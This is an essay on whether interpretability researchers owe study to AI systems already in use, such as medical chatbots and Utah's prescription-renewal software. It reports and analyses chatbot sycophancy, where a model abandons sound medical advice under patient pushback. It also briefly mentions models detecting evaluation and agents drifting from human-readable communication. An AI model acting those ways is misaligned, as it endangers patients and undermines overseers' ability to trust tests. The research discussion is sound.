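# Do interpretability researchers have a duty to study AI systems already in use?

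## What interpretability research is, and what it means for a model to be in use

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs, rather than only recording them. The people who do it work at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes. Some study small networks built only for experiments, while others study large commercial models that already influence what happens to patients, borrowers and job applicants. This choice of subject raises the question of whether interpretability researchers have a duty to try to understand models used in domains where errors can seriously harm people. Few writers have defended exactly this duty, though several have defended similar claims.

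### Weights, activations and the patient who fainted

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers choose a training procedure rather than setting the weights by hand. The procedure adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs score well on the training data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that, as a result, developers almost never understand the mechanisms the network has learned.

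When someone types a question into the trained model, the network converts the text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights ordinarily stay the same from one user to the next. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and read or alter any activation, which no one can do with a living brain, but it is harder to work out what the activations mean.

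*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a patient who tells a medical chatbot that they passed out at home for a few seconds that morning and asks what to do. The chatbot advises going to hospital. The patient objects that this is an overreaction, that it is probably just stress and that a rest will do. The chatbot then agrees, although the patient has given no new medical facts. Researchers call this failure sycophancy. The conversation is invented, but the failure is real, and several groups now measure it.

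They do so mostly by behavioural testing, which means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) shows the usual set-up. The experimenters ask the model a medical question with a verified answer, then reply with a rebuttal based on a false claim. An evaluator judges whether the model's second reply adopts that claim. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) adds a control. Its experimenters use four patient personas to vary separately what the patient believes and how the patient argues, while holding the clinical evidence fixed. Because the evidence doesn't change, any shift towards the patient's belief counts as sycophancy. The models responded to the pushback and not to the belief itself. Larger models and those with medical fine-tuning (extra training on medical material) changed their leading diagnosis less often, but they still changed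 it sometimes.

Tests like these show that a chatbot gives way and under what kind of pressure, but not what inside it causes this. Several explanations fit the fainting conversation equally well. The network may still carry the assessment "this could be dangerous" in its activations while some other process overrides it at the output. The objection may weaken the assessment itself. Or the network may never have made an assessment, and may only have learned to associate the word "fainted" with the advice to see a doctor. A developer would want to repair each of these faults differently, but can't tell from the transcript alone which one occurred.

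Interpretability researchers use several tools. A probe is a small classifier that they train on a model's activations to test whether they carry a given piece of information, such as whether a patient is in danger. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into a large number of features, many of which a person can recognise and label. A circuit is a part of the model's computation that helps produce a particular behaviour, and researchers draw it as a graph of components and the connections between them. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that researchers add while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way.

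Barez and colleagues describe how one would build such a vector for the fainting case. Researchers write pairs of statements, one expressing the resolve to keep an assessment under pressure and the other the wish to please the user. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. The steering vector *v* is the average difference between the paired activations. While the chatbot composes its answer, they replace the activation *h* at that layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. If the chatbot now holds to its advice, the experiment is evidence that the direction causally affects whether it gives way. But Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behaviour by intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying what ordinarily produces it. There is at least some reason to look for such directions, since *The Patient Is Always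 Right?* cites work by Vennemeyer and colleagues that identified sycophancy as distinct linear directions in a model's activations.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that looks for the internal computations behind a behaviour and tests them by intervening on them. A probe alone doesn't qualify, because it can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls a sharp dichotomy between mechanistic interpretability and behavioural testing misleading at best, because behaviour supplies the phenomena to be explained and much of the data that constrains the explanation. For example, someone had to notice the chatbot giving way before anyone could ask why. How much studying a model's internals adds to good behavioural testing is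 a separate dispute.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. By that definition, a researcher can study a model for a year and still not understand it. If researchers had a duty to understand models, they could fail to fulfil it despite honest effort, so a duty to try to understand them is more plausible.

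### Models at work in Utah

A system in use is a model, with the product around it, whose outputs already affect people outside research. The product matters as much as the model. A medical chatbot, for example, comes with its company's instructions, filters and perhaps a nurse who reads flagged conversations, and any of these could stop bad advice from reaching a patient.

Utah has unusually well-documented cases of AI in use. Under the Utah Code, a company can sign an agreement that permits it to deploy AI despite a law that might otherwise prevent it. One such company is Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the programme began in December 2025, covers 190 common medicines and charges $4 a renewal. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026)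 reports that a chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about prescriptions and medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor.

Eleven of the fourteen members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. State officials refused in April 2026, saying that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This prior approval applies only in the first phase. If the record stays good, physicians will next review renewals soon after the software issues them, and in a third phase they will check a random sample. An early status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions no serious safety incidents in about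 three months. According to the same report, an outside team found potential vulnerabilities when it deliberately tried to misuse the system.

*Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) reported that doctors were still approving each prescription renewal in October 2026. The software had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So in roughly six or seven of every hundred requests, the software recommended a renewal that the doctor did not endorse. When the software did not recommend renewal, doctors thought its caution was justified 69% of the time and excessive in the rest. These behavioural measurements show how often the software and doctors disagree, but not what in the software causes the disagreement.

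A second company, Nolla Health, has gone further with an app that writes first prescriptions. Since 5 October 2026, the app has scored the severity of patients' acne from photographs of their faces and chosen among eight creams and other topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-checks at least 10% a month. To move from one stage to the next, the app must agree with the reviewing physician at least 95% of the time and never miss a case that calls for immediate referral to a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

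In other settings, AI only advises. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports a surgeon's account of one case at University of Utah Health. An AI tool found, in a young patient's long medical record, that three male relatives had suffered sudden cardiac death before age 40. The surgeon confirmed the history with the patient, who then received treatment for a potentially lethal heart rhythm problem.

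All of these systems are in use, but they differ in how directly they affect patients. While a doctor approves every renewal, an error by the software does harm only if the doctor also misses it. That protection shrinks when doctors review only a sample of cases. An unchanged model can therefore become more dangerous from one month to the next, and a duty based on how a model is used would have to grow with the danger.

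### Which uses are high-stakes

Here, a high-stakes domain is an area such as medicine, credit, hiring, policing or defence, where an error can seriously harm someone. The category's boundaries are vague. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook decline to commit to a definition and refer readers to the high-risk chapter in the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act.

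The final version of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a workable starting point because it lists high-risk uses. These include certain kinds of biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring and managing workers, access to essential services such as credit and emergency care, policing, migration control, courts and elections. A separate provision covers AI that forms part of regulated products, including many medical devices. The Act places legal duties on those who supply or use such systems, but none on researchers as such.

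The list is too narrow in places to serve as a guide to what researchers should study. It leaves out military and national-security systems, and within banking it covers credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, though a false accusation of fraud can also cut a person off from their money. It also depends on what the supplier intends a product for, so it includes a product sold for sorting emergency patients but may well leave out a general-purpose assistant, even when the patient who fainted asks it the same question.

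The list is too broad in other places. Software that decides who sees a job advertisement is in the same category as software that filters out applicants. A listed product can also be legally high-risk from the day it goes on sale, before anyone relies on it.

The Act's list is therefore best treated as a presumption of high stakes, with defence added and general assistants judged by what people actually ask them. Even so, the stakes depend more on the task than on the field. Medicine is a high-stakes field, but Nolla's chief executive argues, with some justice, that the main risks of acne creams are redness, dryness or peeling. Renewing a long-term medicine for someone whose health has changed is riskier.

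Kästner and Crook also give the contrasting case of CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers traced the error to internal units that respond to both pictures and text. CLIP was not in use in high-stakes domains, Kästner and Crook note, but an airport scanner with the same weakness would be.

### Open-weight and closed models

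Whether a researcher can look inside a system in use depends first on who holds its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private and lets others send questions and receive answers, usually for a fee. An outside researcher could run the fainting conversation on a closed chatbot a thousand times and learn a good deal about when it gives way, but could not train a probe on it or add a steering vector. Those methods require reading or changing the model's activations, and Barez and colleagues note that this access is often unavailable once a model is deployed.

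A company's own researchers can, in principle, inspect the models it deploys. Outside researchers may be unable to, even when the deployed system is built on an open-weight model. For example, a company can train an open-weight model further on its own medical records and keep the altered weights private, so outsiders can inspect only the original model.

### Reasons, duties and whose they are

Neglecting a duty without excuse is wrong, and others may fairly complain about it, whereas ignoring a good reason to act may only be a poor choice. Philosophers since Kant have divided duties into perfect and imperfect ones. A perfect duty, such as keeping a promise, requires a definite act every time. An imperfect duty, such as helping people in need, requires a real effort but leaves open when and how to make it. A perfect duty to study systems in use would oblige a researcher to examine every such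 system within reach, which is implausible. An imperfect duty would require researchers to devote a real share of their work to these systems.

Some duties, called role obligations, come with a position. For example, a doctor on shift must assess a patient who has fainted, even though a bystander in the waiting room need not. An engineer whose job is to make a chatbot safe plainly has such obligations. It is much less clear whether "interpretability researcher" is a role that carries them, as "doctor" is, or only a description of what someone studies.

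A duty can also fall on a group. Interpretability researchers might collectively owe it to patients to ensure that somebody examines medical chatbots. That duty would not by itself determine what any one researcher must do, and if each waited for the others, the group would fail in its duty but no individual would obviously be to blame.

Finally, the principle that "ought" implies "can" means that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Under this principle, outsiders have no duty to trace circuits in a closed model. But it does not obviously excuse them from doing what they can, such as testing the model from outside, asking its developer for access or studying a similar open-weight model.

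Three questions are easy to confuse in discussions of responsible research. Does a system's use in a high-stakes domain give researchers a reason to study it? Is that reason strong enough, and of the right kind, to amount to a duty? If there is a duty, does it fall on the company's own staff, the hospital that bought the product, the regulator that allowed it, or any researcher with the skill to help? Answering yes to one question does not settle the next. For example, someone could agree that the case of the fainting patient gives every interpretability researcher some reason to study the chatbot's internals, but see nothing wrong with a doctoral student working on toy networks instead. The same person could still insist that the company selling the chatbot must find out why it gives way.

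## The case that researchers owe study to systems already in use

At least four arguments start from a case like the fainting patient's and conclude that researchers have a duty to study systems already in use. Each relies partly on published work but also needs steps that are missing from that work.

### Preventing serious harm at a modest cost

The philosopher Peter Singer was writing *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. The essay, about what people in rich countries owed the refugees, relies on a principle with a strong and a weak form. In its strong form, we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The weak form applies only to very bad things that we can prevent without sacrificing anything morally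 significant. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter so little compared with a death.

Applied to interpretability, the argument runs as follows:

1. Errors by AI systems in high-stakes domains can harm people very badly.
2. Interpretability researchers can help prevent such errors by studying those systems.
3. They can do this without giving up anything morally significant (or, in the strong version, anything comparably important).
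4. People who can prevent something very bad at such a cost ought to do so.

Therefore, interpretability researchers ought to study AI systems in use in high-stakes domains.

Only the last premise is Singer's. A *Study Guide* to the essay lays out Singer's argument in much the same form, but with the premise that donations to effective charities prevent deaths in place of the claim about research. The claim about donations was fairly easy to check. Singer cited an estimate that £464 million would keep the refugees alive for a year, or roughly £50 each. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a year spent studying a medical chatbot. The study prevents harm only if the researcher finds the cause of the bad advice, the company hears of it and the company changes the product. If each step had an even chance of success, independently of the others, seven studies in eight would prevent no harm.

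Still, looking inside a model can sometimes reveal a danger. Dent (2018), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, describes a model that had learned from medical data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals put these patients in intensive care and the extra attention saved them. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low. More data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, but a doctor who could read it would have seen the problem.

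Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a more recent example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. One team planted a flaw in a model, and several others tried to work out what was wrong with it. Multiple teams succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, which researchers studying a product on sale rarely know, and Amodei concedes that a gap remains between theory and practical value. The second premise is therefore true of some studies and not of others, and researchers can seldom tell in advance which. This makes the case less simple than the pond example, though a small chance of preventing grave harm to many people may still justify a lot of effort.

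The two forms of the principle also differ in how much they require researchers to give up. Suppose a doctoral student has spent two years studying toy networks. Switching to a medical chatbot would set back the student's career and forgo whatever others might have learned from the toy networks. These losses are morally significant, so the weak principle does not require the switch. The strong principle might, if the harm prevented were great enough, though many people who would wade into the pond reject a morality that demanding.

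Some choices, however, require almost no sacrifice. A researcher testing a new kind of probe may have several open-weight models that would do equally well. If hospitals run products built on one of them, and the experiment has a real chance of finding something useful to those hospitals, even the weak principle favours choosing that model. This is a much smaller demand than the argument's conclusion suggests, but it is the hardest part to reject.

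Singer's principle applies to me whether I am the only person who could help or one of millions. A bystander at the pond is no less bound to act because other bystanders are doing nothing. Singer also considers a donor who reasons that nobody need give more than £5, because the refugees would have enough if everyone gave that much. The reasoning fails because not everyone will give £5. A critic might object that a principle that applies to everyone singles out no researcher, but the fact that hundreds of colleagues could examine a chatbot doesn't excuse a researcher when none of them is doing so.

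A defender can reply to the critic that a principle can bind everyone and still require different things of different people. Singer holds that distance in itself is morally irrelevant, but allows that being better placed to judge what someone needs, or to provide it, would be a reason to help that person first. Having the relevant skill is a reason of the same kind. A nurse can report that the chatbot gave in to a patient, but tracing the cause takes training that the nurse doesn't have.

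This reply answers the objection but narrows the duty. If what matters is how much harm someone can prevent, a well-paid researcher may prevent more by giving half their salary to famine relief than by studying a chatbot, and Singer's principle would then require the donation. The principle supports a duty to study systems in use only where such study is among the best things the researcher could do, or where it takes so little effort that it displaces nothing better.

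The duty also depends on what others are already doing. Singer grants that once many people have given to a relief effort, later donors need not give more than is still needed. Likewise, if a company's own staff have already examined a chatbot thoroughly, outsiders have less reason to repeat the work. So the argument needs evidence that researchers neglect systems in use.

### A scarce skill

The second argument starts from the small number of people who can do this work:

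1. The hospitals, agencies and patients who rely on AI systems mostly can't judge how those systems work.
2. Few people have the skill to find out.
3. When few people are able to prevent a harm, the duty to prevent it falls more heavily on each of them.

Therefore, the duty to study systems in use falls heavily on interpretability researchers.

Dent, a researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center, comes close to stating this. Dent argues that agencies that buy decision-making software generally can't assess its models and assumptions, so the burden is on those who have the information to be honest and forthcoming with it. Dent's best evidence comes from two researchers who filed 42 public-records requests in 23 American states about predictive software that governments used. Only one jurisdiction could supply information about the algorithms and how they were developed. Some of the others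 cited agreements with their suppliers, and many seemed unconcerned that they didn't understand what they had bought.

But Dent is addressing researchers who helped to make the software. They know things about it that the buyer doesn't, and they helped to create the risk. Dent says they have a duty to think about consequences and disclose their assumptions, which they can do without any new research. An outside interpretability researcher had no part in making the product and knows no more about it than the buyer does, but is able to learn more. Dent does not claim that being able to find something out creates a duty to do so, and that claim goes well beyond a duty to disclose what one already knows.

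The third premise has some support from ordinary cases. If a passenger collapses on a plane with only one doctor on board, that doctor can't leave the matter to someone else. Scarcity matters because it makes it less likely that anyone else will help, and so raises the difference each skilled person can make. This is mostly compatible with Singer's view that the number of potential helpers doesn't lessen anyone's obligation, though his view may seem to imply that a shortage can't increase it either. Singer is talking about cases where other people could help and don't.

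The doctor on the plane, though, has one patient and nothing more important to do. An interpretability researcher could study any of many products, improve the methods that everyone else uses, or look for signs of deception in unreleased models. All of these tasks need the same scarce skill, so its scarcity is a reason not to waste it, but not a reason to use it on prescription software in particular. The argument adds to Singer's by explaining why a researcher's choice of subject matters more than most people's choice of work.

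### Work that its authors defend by its uses

A third argument makes the duty depend on what researchers have said:

1. Interpretability researchers win funding, jobs and publication partly by pointing to high-stakes uses of AI that their work will make safer.
2. People who gain support by pointing to a purpose are answerable for pursuing it.

Therefore, interpretability researchers are answerable for serving high-stakes uses.

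Both premises are reconstructions. The nearest published complaint is about the quality of the research, not a broken commitment. In *Position*, a paper on explainable AI (the wider field of methods for making models' outputs understandable), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations rarely influence real work and that researchers keep inventing methods before settling what the methods are for. Of the 617 conference papers they examined, 76% claimed to demonstrate some concrete downstream benefit, but only 11% included a study with human users.

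This gap is embarrassing for the field, but it does not establish the first premise. The 76% includes papers whose claimed benefit was debugging a model or improving its performance, which may have nothing to do with hospitals or banks. Amodei's essay is a clearer example of the appeal the premise describes. He mentions finance, safety-critical settings and mortgage assessment as areas where better interpretability could remove a barrier to using AI. He adds that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage in industries that highly value explanations.

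The second premise is plausible when the commitment is definite. A team that takes a grant to study models used in intensive care, then spends it on studying chess programs, has wronged the funder. The premise is less plausible when an author has only remarked in an introduction that opaque models are worrying in medicine, and that author could fix the problem by deleting the remark. At most, then, the argument establishes a duty to serve the uses one cites or stop citing them. It doesn't apply to a theorist who promised only to find out how networks learn. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly aim their criticism mainly at methods that supposedly help users, not at research on models' internals for scientific understanding.

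It is also unclear whether patients could complain of a breach. If the duty arises from what a researcher told a foundation, the researcher owes it to the foundation, which could agree to a change of plan. Public funding strengthens the patients' position somewhat, because they are among the people who paid, but the duty would then cover only what the public paid for.

### Explanations for people whom decisions affect

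The last argument begins with the person on the receiving end:

1. Decision-makers owe an explanation to the people whose lives their decisions shape.
2. When a decision depends on an opaque model, nobody can give that explanation unless someone first makes the model intelligible.
3. Those who are able to make it intelligible have a duty to do so.

Therefore, interpretability researchers have a duty to make models used in such decisions intelligible.

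The political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a version of the first premise in *The Right to Explanation* (2021). She bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. If someone refused a loan learns that the bank counts missed payments, they can correct a mistake in the record, or pay on time and apply again. They can do neither if they learn only that a computer made the decision. Vredenburgh argues that an interest grounds a right when it is weighty and widely shared, faces a standing threat, and can be protected without too great a burden. Here the threat is opacity, and the protection is an explanation of the rules, roughly an account of what justifies them and how they led to the decision.

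Vredenburgh makes this case for hierarchical institutions that people can't freely avoid. That fits courts and tax offices well, and arguably banks too, when someone needs credit to buy a home. It doesn't obviously fit the patient who fainted, since he or she chose to consult a chatbot and could close it. Utah's patients can also still go to a doctor for a prescription. So this argument is strongest in public administration, credit and perhaps hiring, while the argument from preventing harm is at least as strong in medicine.

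Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, start from duties instead of rights. They follow Simone Weil, who held that a right has effect only through the corresponding obligation, and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. In their main example, a small business owner asks a bank to judge a loan application on merit. The claim has moral authority only if the owner would still accept it in the bank employee's place. Both people must therefore be able to give and assess reasons, and to imagine being in the other's position. Brand and Nannini argue that a machine can do neither in the way a human can. An employee who approves whatever an opaque model recommends can offer no reason except the recommendation, and so becomes an instrument of the model. Explanations have moral value, on this view, because they let the employee consider the model's grounds and adopt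 or reject them.

This may ask too much of the employee. A doctor can have good reason to prescribe a drug because trials show that it works, even if nobody knows how, and an employee might similarly rely on a model with a well-tested record. The applicant could still complain that a good record on average doesn't explain the decision in their own case, and Brand and Nannini's argument is more convincing on this point.

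Even if the bank owes the applicant an explanation, the argument must still show that researchers have a duty, and its third premise looks false as a general rule. A defendant's right to a lawyer obliges the state to provide one, but does not oblige any given law student to go into criminal defence. Brand and Nannini write of a binding obligation to develop explainable AI as well as to use it, which is closer to a duty on researchers than Vredenburgh's right is. But their examples concern banks and the people who operate AI systems, and they don't say which researchers, if any, must develop explainable AI. Seth Lazar's related argument, as summarised in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, also concerns those in power. He argues that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible.

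The bank could also do without an interpretability researcher by using a model simple enough for people to understand, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

Some philosophers dispute the right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people want may be difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Nobody has a duty to produce an explanation that is impossible, but if the explanations are only difficult to extract, research could make them available, and an institution that insists on using opaque models has a strong reason to pay for that research. A researcher it hires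 would have a duty under the contract, while other researchers would have, at most, a reason to help.

### What Amodei and Horvitz and West say about urgency

Calls to speed up interpretability research might seem to establish a duty to study systems already in use. Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing power of AI models. He bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would work like a medical scan, reliably diagnosing problems even in very advanced models. But he also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, which might leave too little time. Anthropic's target was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

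Amodei does not say that researchers have a duty to join in. He lists what they *can* do, encourages rival companies to spend more, and tells academics that much of the work doesn't need huge computers. Amodei does write that "we should" speed up interpretability, but recommends this alongside transparency laws and export controls on chips, as policy advice rather than a claim about what each researcher owes. The essay's strongest moral language is that it would be "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such powerful systems work, but humanity could avoid that ignorance without any particular researcher changing subject. Amodei also opposes legally requiring companies to run interpretability tests for now, because the practice is too undeveloped for it to be clear what a law should require. Anyone who proposes a moral duty has a similar difficulty in saying what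 it would require.

The essay also argues for urgency mostly because of future models. Amodei writes that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes settings. Eight months later, Doctronic's software began renewing prescriptions in Utah, so opacity is no longer a reliable barrier, if it ever was. Where opacity still keeps AI out, better interpretability would help companies deploy it. Research would then make some systems safer for patients and borrowers but expose them to others, and an argument based on preventing harm has to count both effects.

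Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL gave a newer warning in the journal Science in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they fear that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it. AI systems now help to design other AI systems, so performance can improve while fewer people understand why. AI agents that communicate with one another may drift away from language that humans can follow. Long-running assistants may learn their users' fears and need for belonging while the users learn little about the assistants. Horvitz and West argue that even partial understanding is useful, especially when it reveals a risk before it becomes too entrenched to remove.

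They come closer than Amodei to telling researchers what to study. In TechRadar's paraphrase, researchers should closely study networks of communicating agents and encourage forms of communication that people can still understand. They also want tests that resemble real conditions of use, because models increasingly detect when someone is evaluating them. TechRadar reports these as recommendations, without any argument that researchers who study something else do wrong, or that the use of AI in medicine or banking creates a duty to study it.

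Urgency strengthens the argument from preventing harm, since research that comes too late prevents none. But it doesn't settle which models researchers should study first. Someone persuaded by Amodei might reasonably study the most capable model available, even if no hospital uses it, rather than a weaker model that thousands of patients consult every day.

### Do researchers neglect systems in use?

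The most relevant count of AI safety research is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). A keyword search for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "interpretability" roughly halved the collection. A language model then classified 1,178 of the remaining papers as concerning safety and reliability (795 academic and 383 corporate). It assigned each of these to one of eight categories, including interpretability and transparency, based on its title and abstract.

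Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, Google DeepMind produced the most generative AI papers, 969, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 878 and Stanford with 828. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic 62, but their papers averaged 278 and 131 citations, compared with 22 for the academic papers. Safety and reliability made up about 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'. The companies' safety work concentrated on testing models and on alignment, or getting a model to behave as people intend.

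Strauss and colleagues also searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and behaviours. The counts below divide credit for each paper among its institutions, and the last column shows how much of the work on each topic the team classed as safety research.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
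| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behaviour, including sycophancy | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commerce, including hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these topics account for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. The universities published a little over twice as many papers overall as the companies, but about six times as many on medicine. The version of *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* in the journal IEEE Access (2026) cites commercial pressure and concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) as the reasons the companies' attention to deployment problems is declining.

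The figures measure neglect only roughly. The 6% and 4% are shares of all generative AI research, including work on making models faster or better at drawing, which has little reason to mention hospitals. Without an estimate of how much medical research the risks call for, a low share doesn't show that there is too little. The search terms are also narrow. For medicine, Strauss and colleagues list "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", which could miss a paper about a chatbot that gives patients bad advice. They have no category for policing or defence. The count may also include papers that mention hospitals but study models no hospital has used.

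Strauss and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to logs of how people use deployed systems, incident reports, and records of what the systems did. Most of the research they find missing is not interpretability. They cite Amodei's essay as an example of misplaced priorities, because Anthropic was promoting research on models' inner workings while documenting real misuse of its products, such as recruitment fraud, without investing proportionately in safeguards after release. Someone could accept every number in the table and conclude that interpretability researchers should stop studying models' internals and request access to the logs instead.

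Moshkovitz and colleagues studied explainability research, including interpretability. They selected papers by keyword from three major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to 2025, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, confirm the topic. The model then answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 papers. Of these papers, 77% presented a new method, 11% included a formal definition of explanation, and 19% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. Applications to images were more common than applications to language, at 46% against 26%, even though chatbots now advise patients.

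Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it 88% of the time. The sample was small compared with the more than 12,000 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 70%. They used the model only to record what papers claimed, not to judge whether the claims were true.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining an existing model. About 71% worked in academia and 18% in industry. When asked about a recent project, 44% said the method had helped significantly and another 32% said it had helped moderately. But 44% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38% had trouble fitting the method into their existing work. Only about 9% had used explanations to comply with regulations. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found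 the methods useful may have been more likely to respond. Only four of the 34 had used mechanistic interpretability, which is too few to draw conclusions about that branch.

None of this shows how often interpretability researchers study systems in use. The closest of the 20 questions is whether a paper mainly concerns models other than neural networks. None covers which model the authors examined, whether anyone had deployed it, or what for. The survey of practitioners has the same gap, and Strauss and colleagues did not record which models were examined in the papers in their interpretability category. Both collections end in the first half of 2025, before software began renewing prescriptions in Utah.

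To settle whether interpretability researchers neglect systems in use, someone would have to list the model studied in each interpretability paper and find out who was using that model, or a product built on it, at the time of the research. The second step would be hard, because companies often don't disclose which models their products run on. Until someone does both, the claim of neglect remains a reasonable suspicion, and the argument from preventing harm is only as strong as that suspicion.

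## The case that the duty falls on those who build, deploy and regulate

A company built the chatbot that gave in to the fainting patient, sold it and earns money from it. On a natural view, that company has the duty to find out how the chatbot works, and outside researchers have no such duty unless someone hires them. If nobody has examined the chatbot, researchers who were working on other models are not the obvious people to blame.

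People accept the same rule in other settings. A factory that discharges waste into a river has to test the waste at its own expense. Chemists who live downstream may volunteer to help, but they do nothing wrong if they work on something else. The factory created the risk and keeps the profit, so it would be unfair to make people who did neither responsible for studying the risk. It would also be unwise, because a company that expects volunteers to find its product's faults has less reason to look for them before selling it.

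Outsiders have no duty to trace circuits in a closed model, because they can't. But a company that can't understand its own product isn't excused, because it can still stop selling it.

Hospitals and regulators share the duty with developers. A hospital usually can't inspect a chatbot's weights, but it can refuse to buy the chatbot, and if it does buy it, it sees what happens to patients afterwards. A regulator can demand evidence from both the developer and the hospital. Utah's officials share the duty especially directly because they agreed to relax the law so that companies could try out prescribing software on patients.

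"If you can't understand it, don't use it" is too strict as a general rule. At University of Utah Health, the surgeon whose AI tool found a history of sudden deaths in a patient's family did not need to know how the tool worked, because the patient could confirm the history. Without the tool, someone might have died. The rule is more convincing where nobody can easily check the output before it takes effect, as when a risk score influences whether someone stays in jail.

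### Rudin's alternative to explaining opaque models

The best-known defence of this remedy, Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), uses COMPAS as a central example. COMPAS is a commercial product that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, and its formula is a trade secret.

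Rudin compares COMPAS with three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. The rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed cases on the Broward data.

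CORELS searches for the list of rules *f* that minimises

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*).

The number λ sets how heavily the algorithm penalizes complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches are hard in general, but this one took less than a minute.

A defendant can check a score based on three rules against their own record, but mistakes easily slip through when the score uses 130 factors. Rudin notes that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all surveys will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%.) A prisoner could serve extra years because of such an error, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin calls this a conflict of responsibility.

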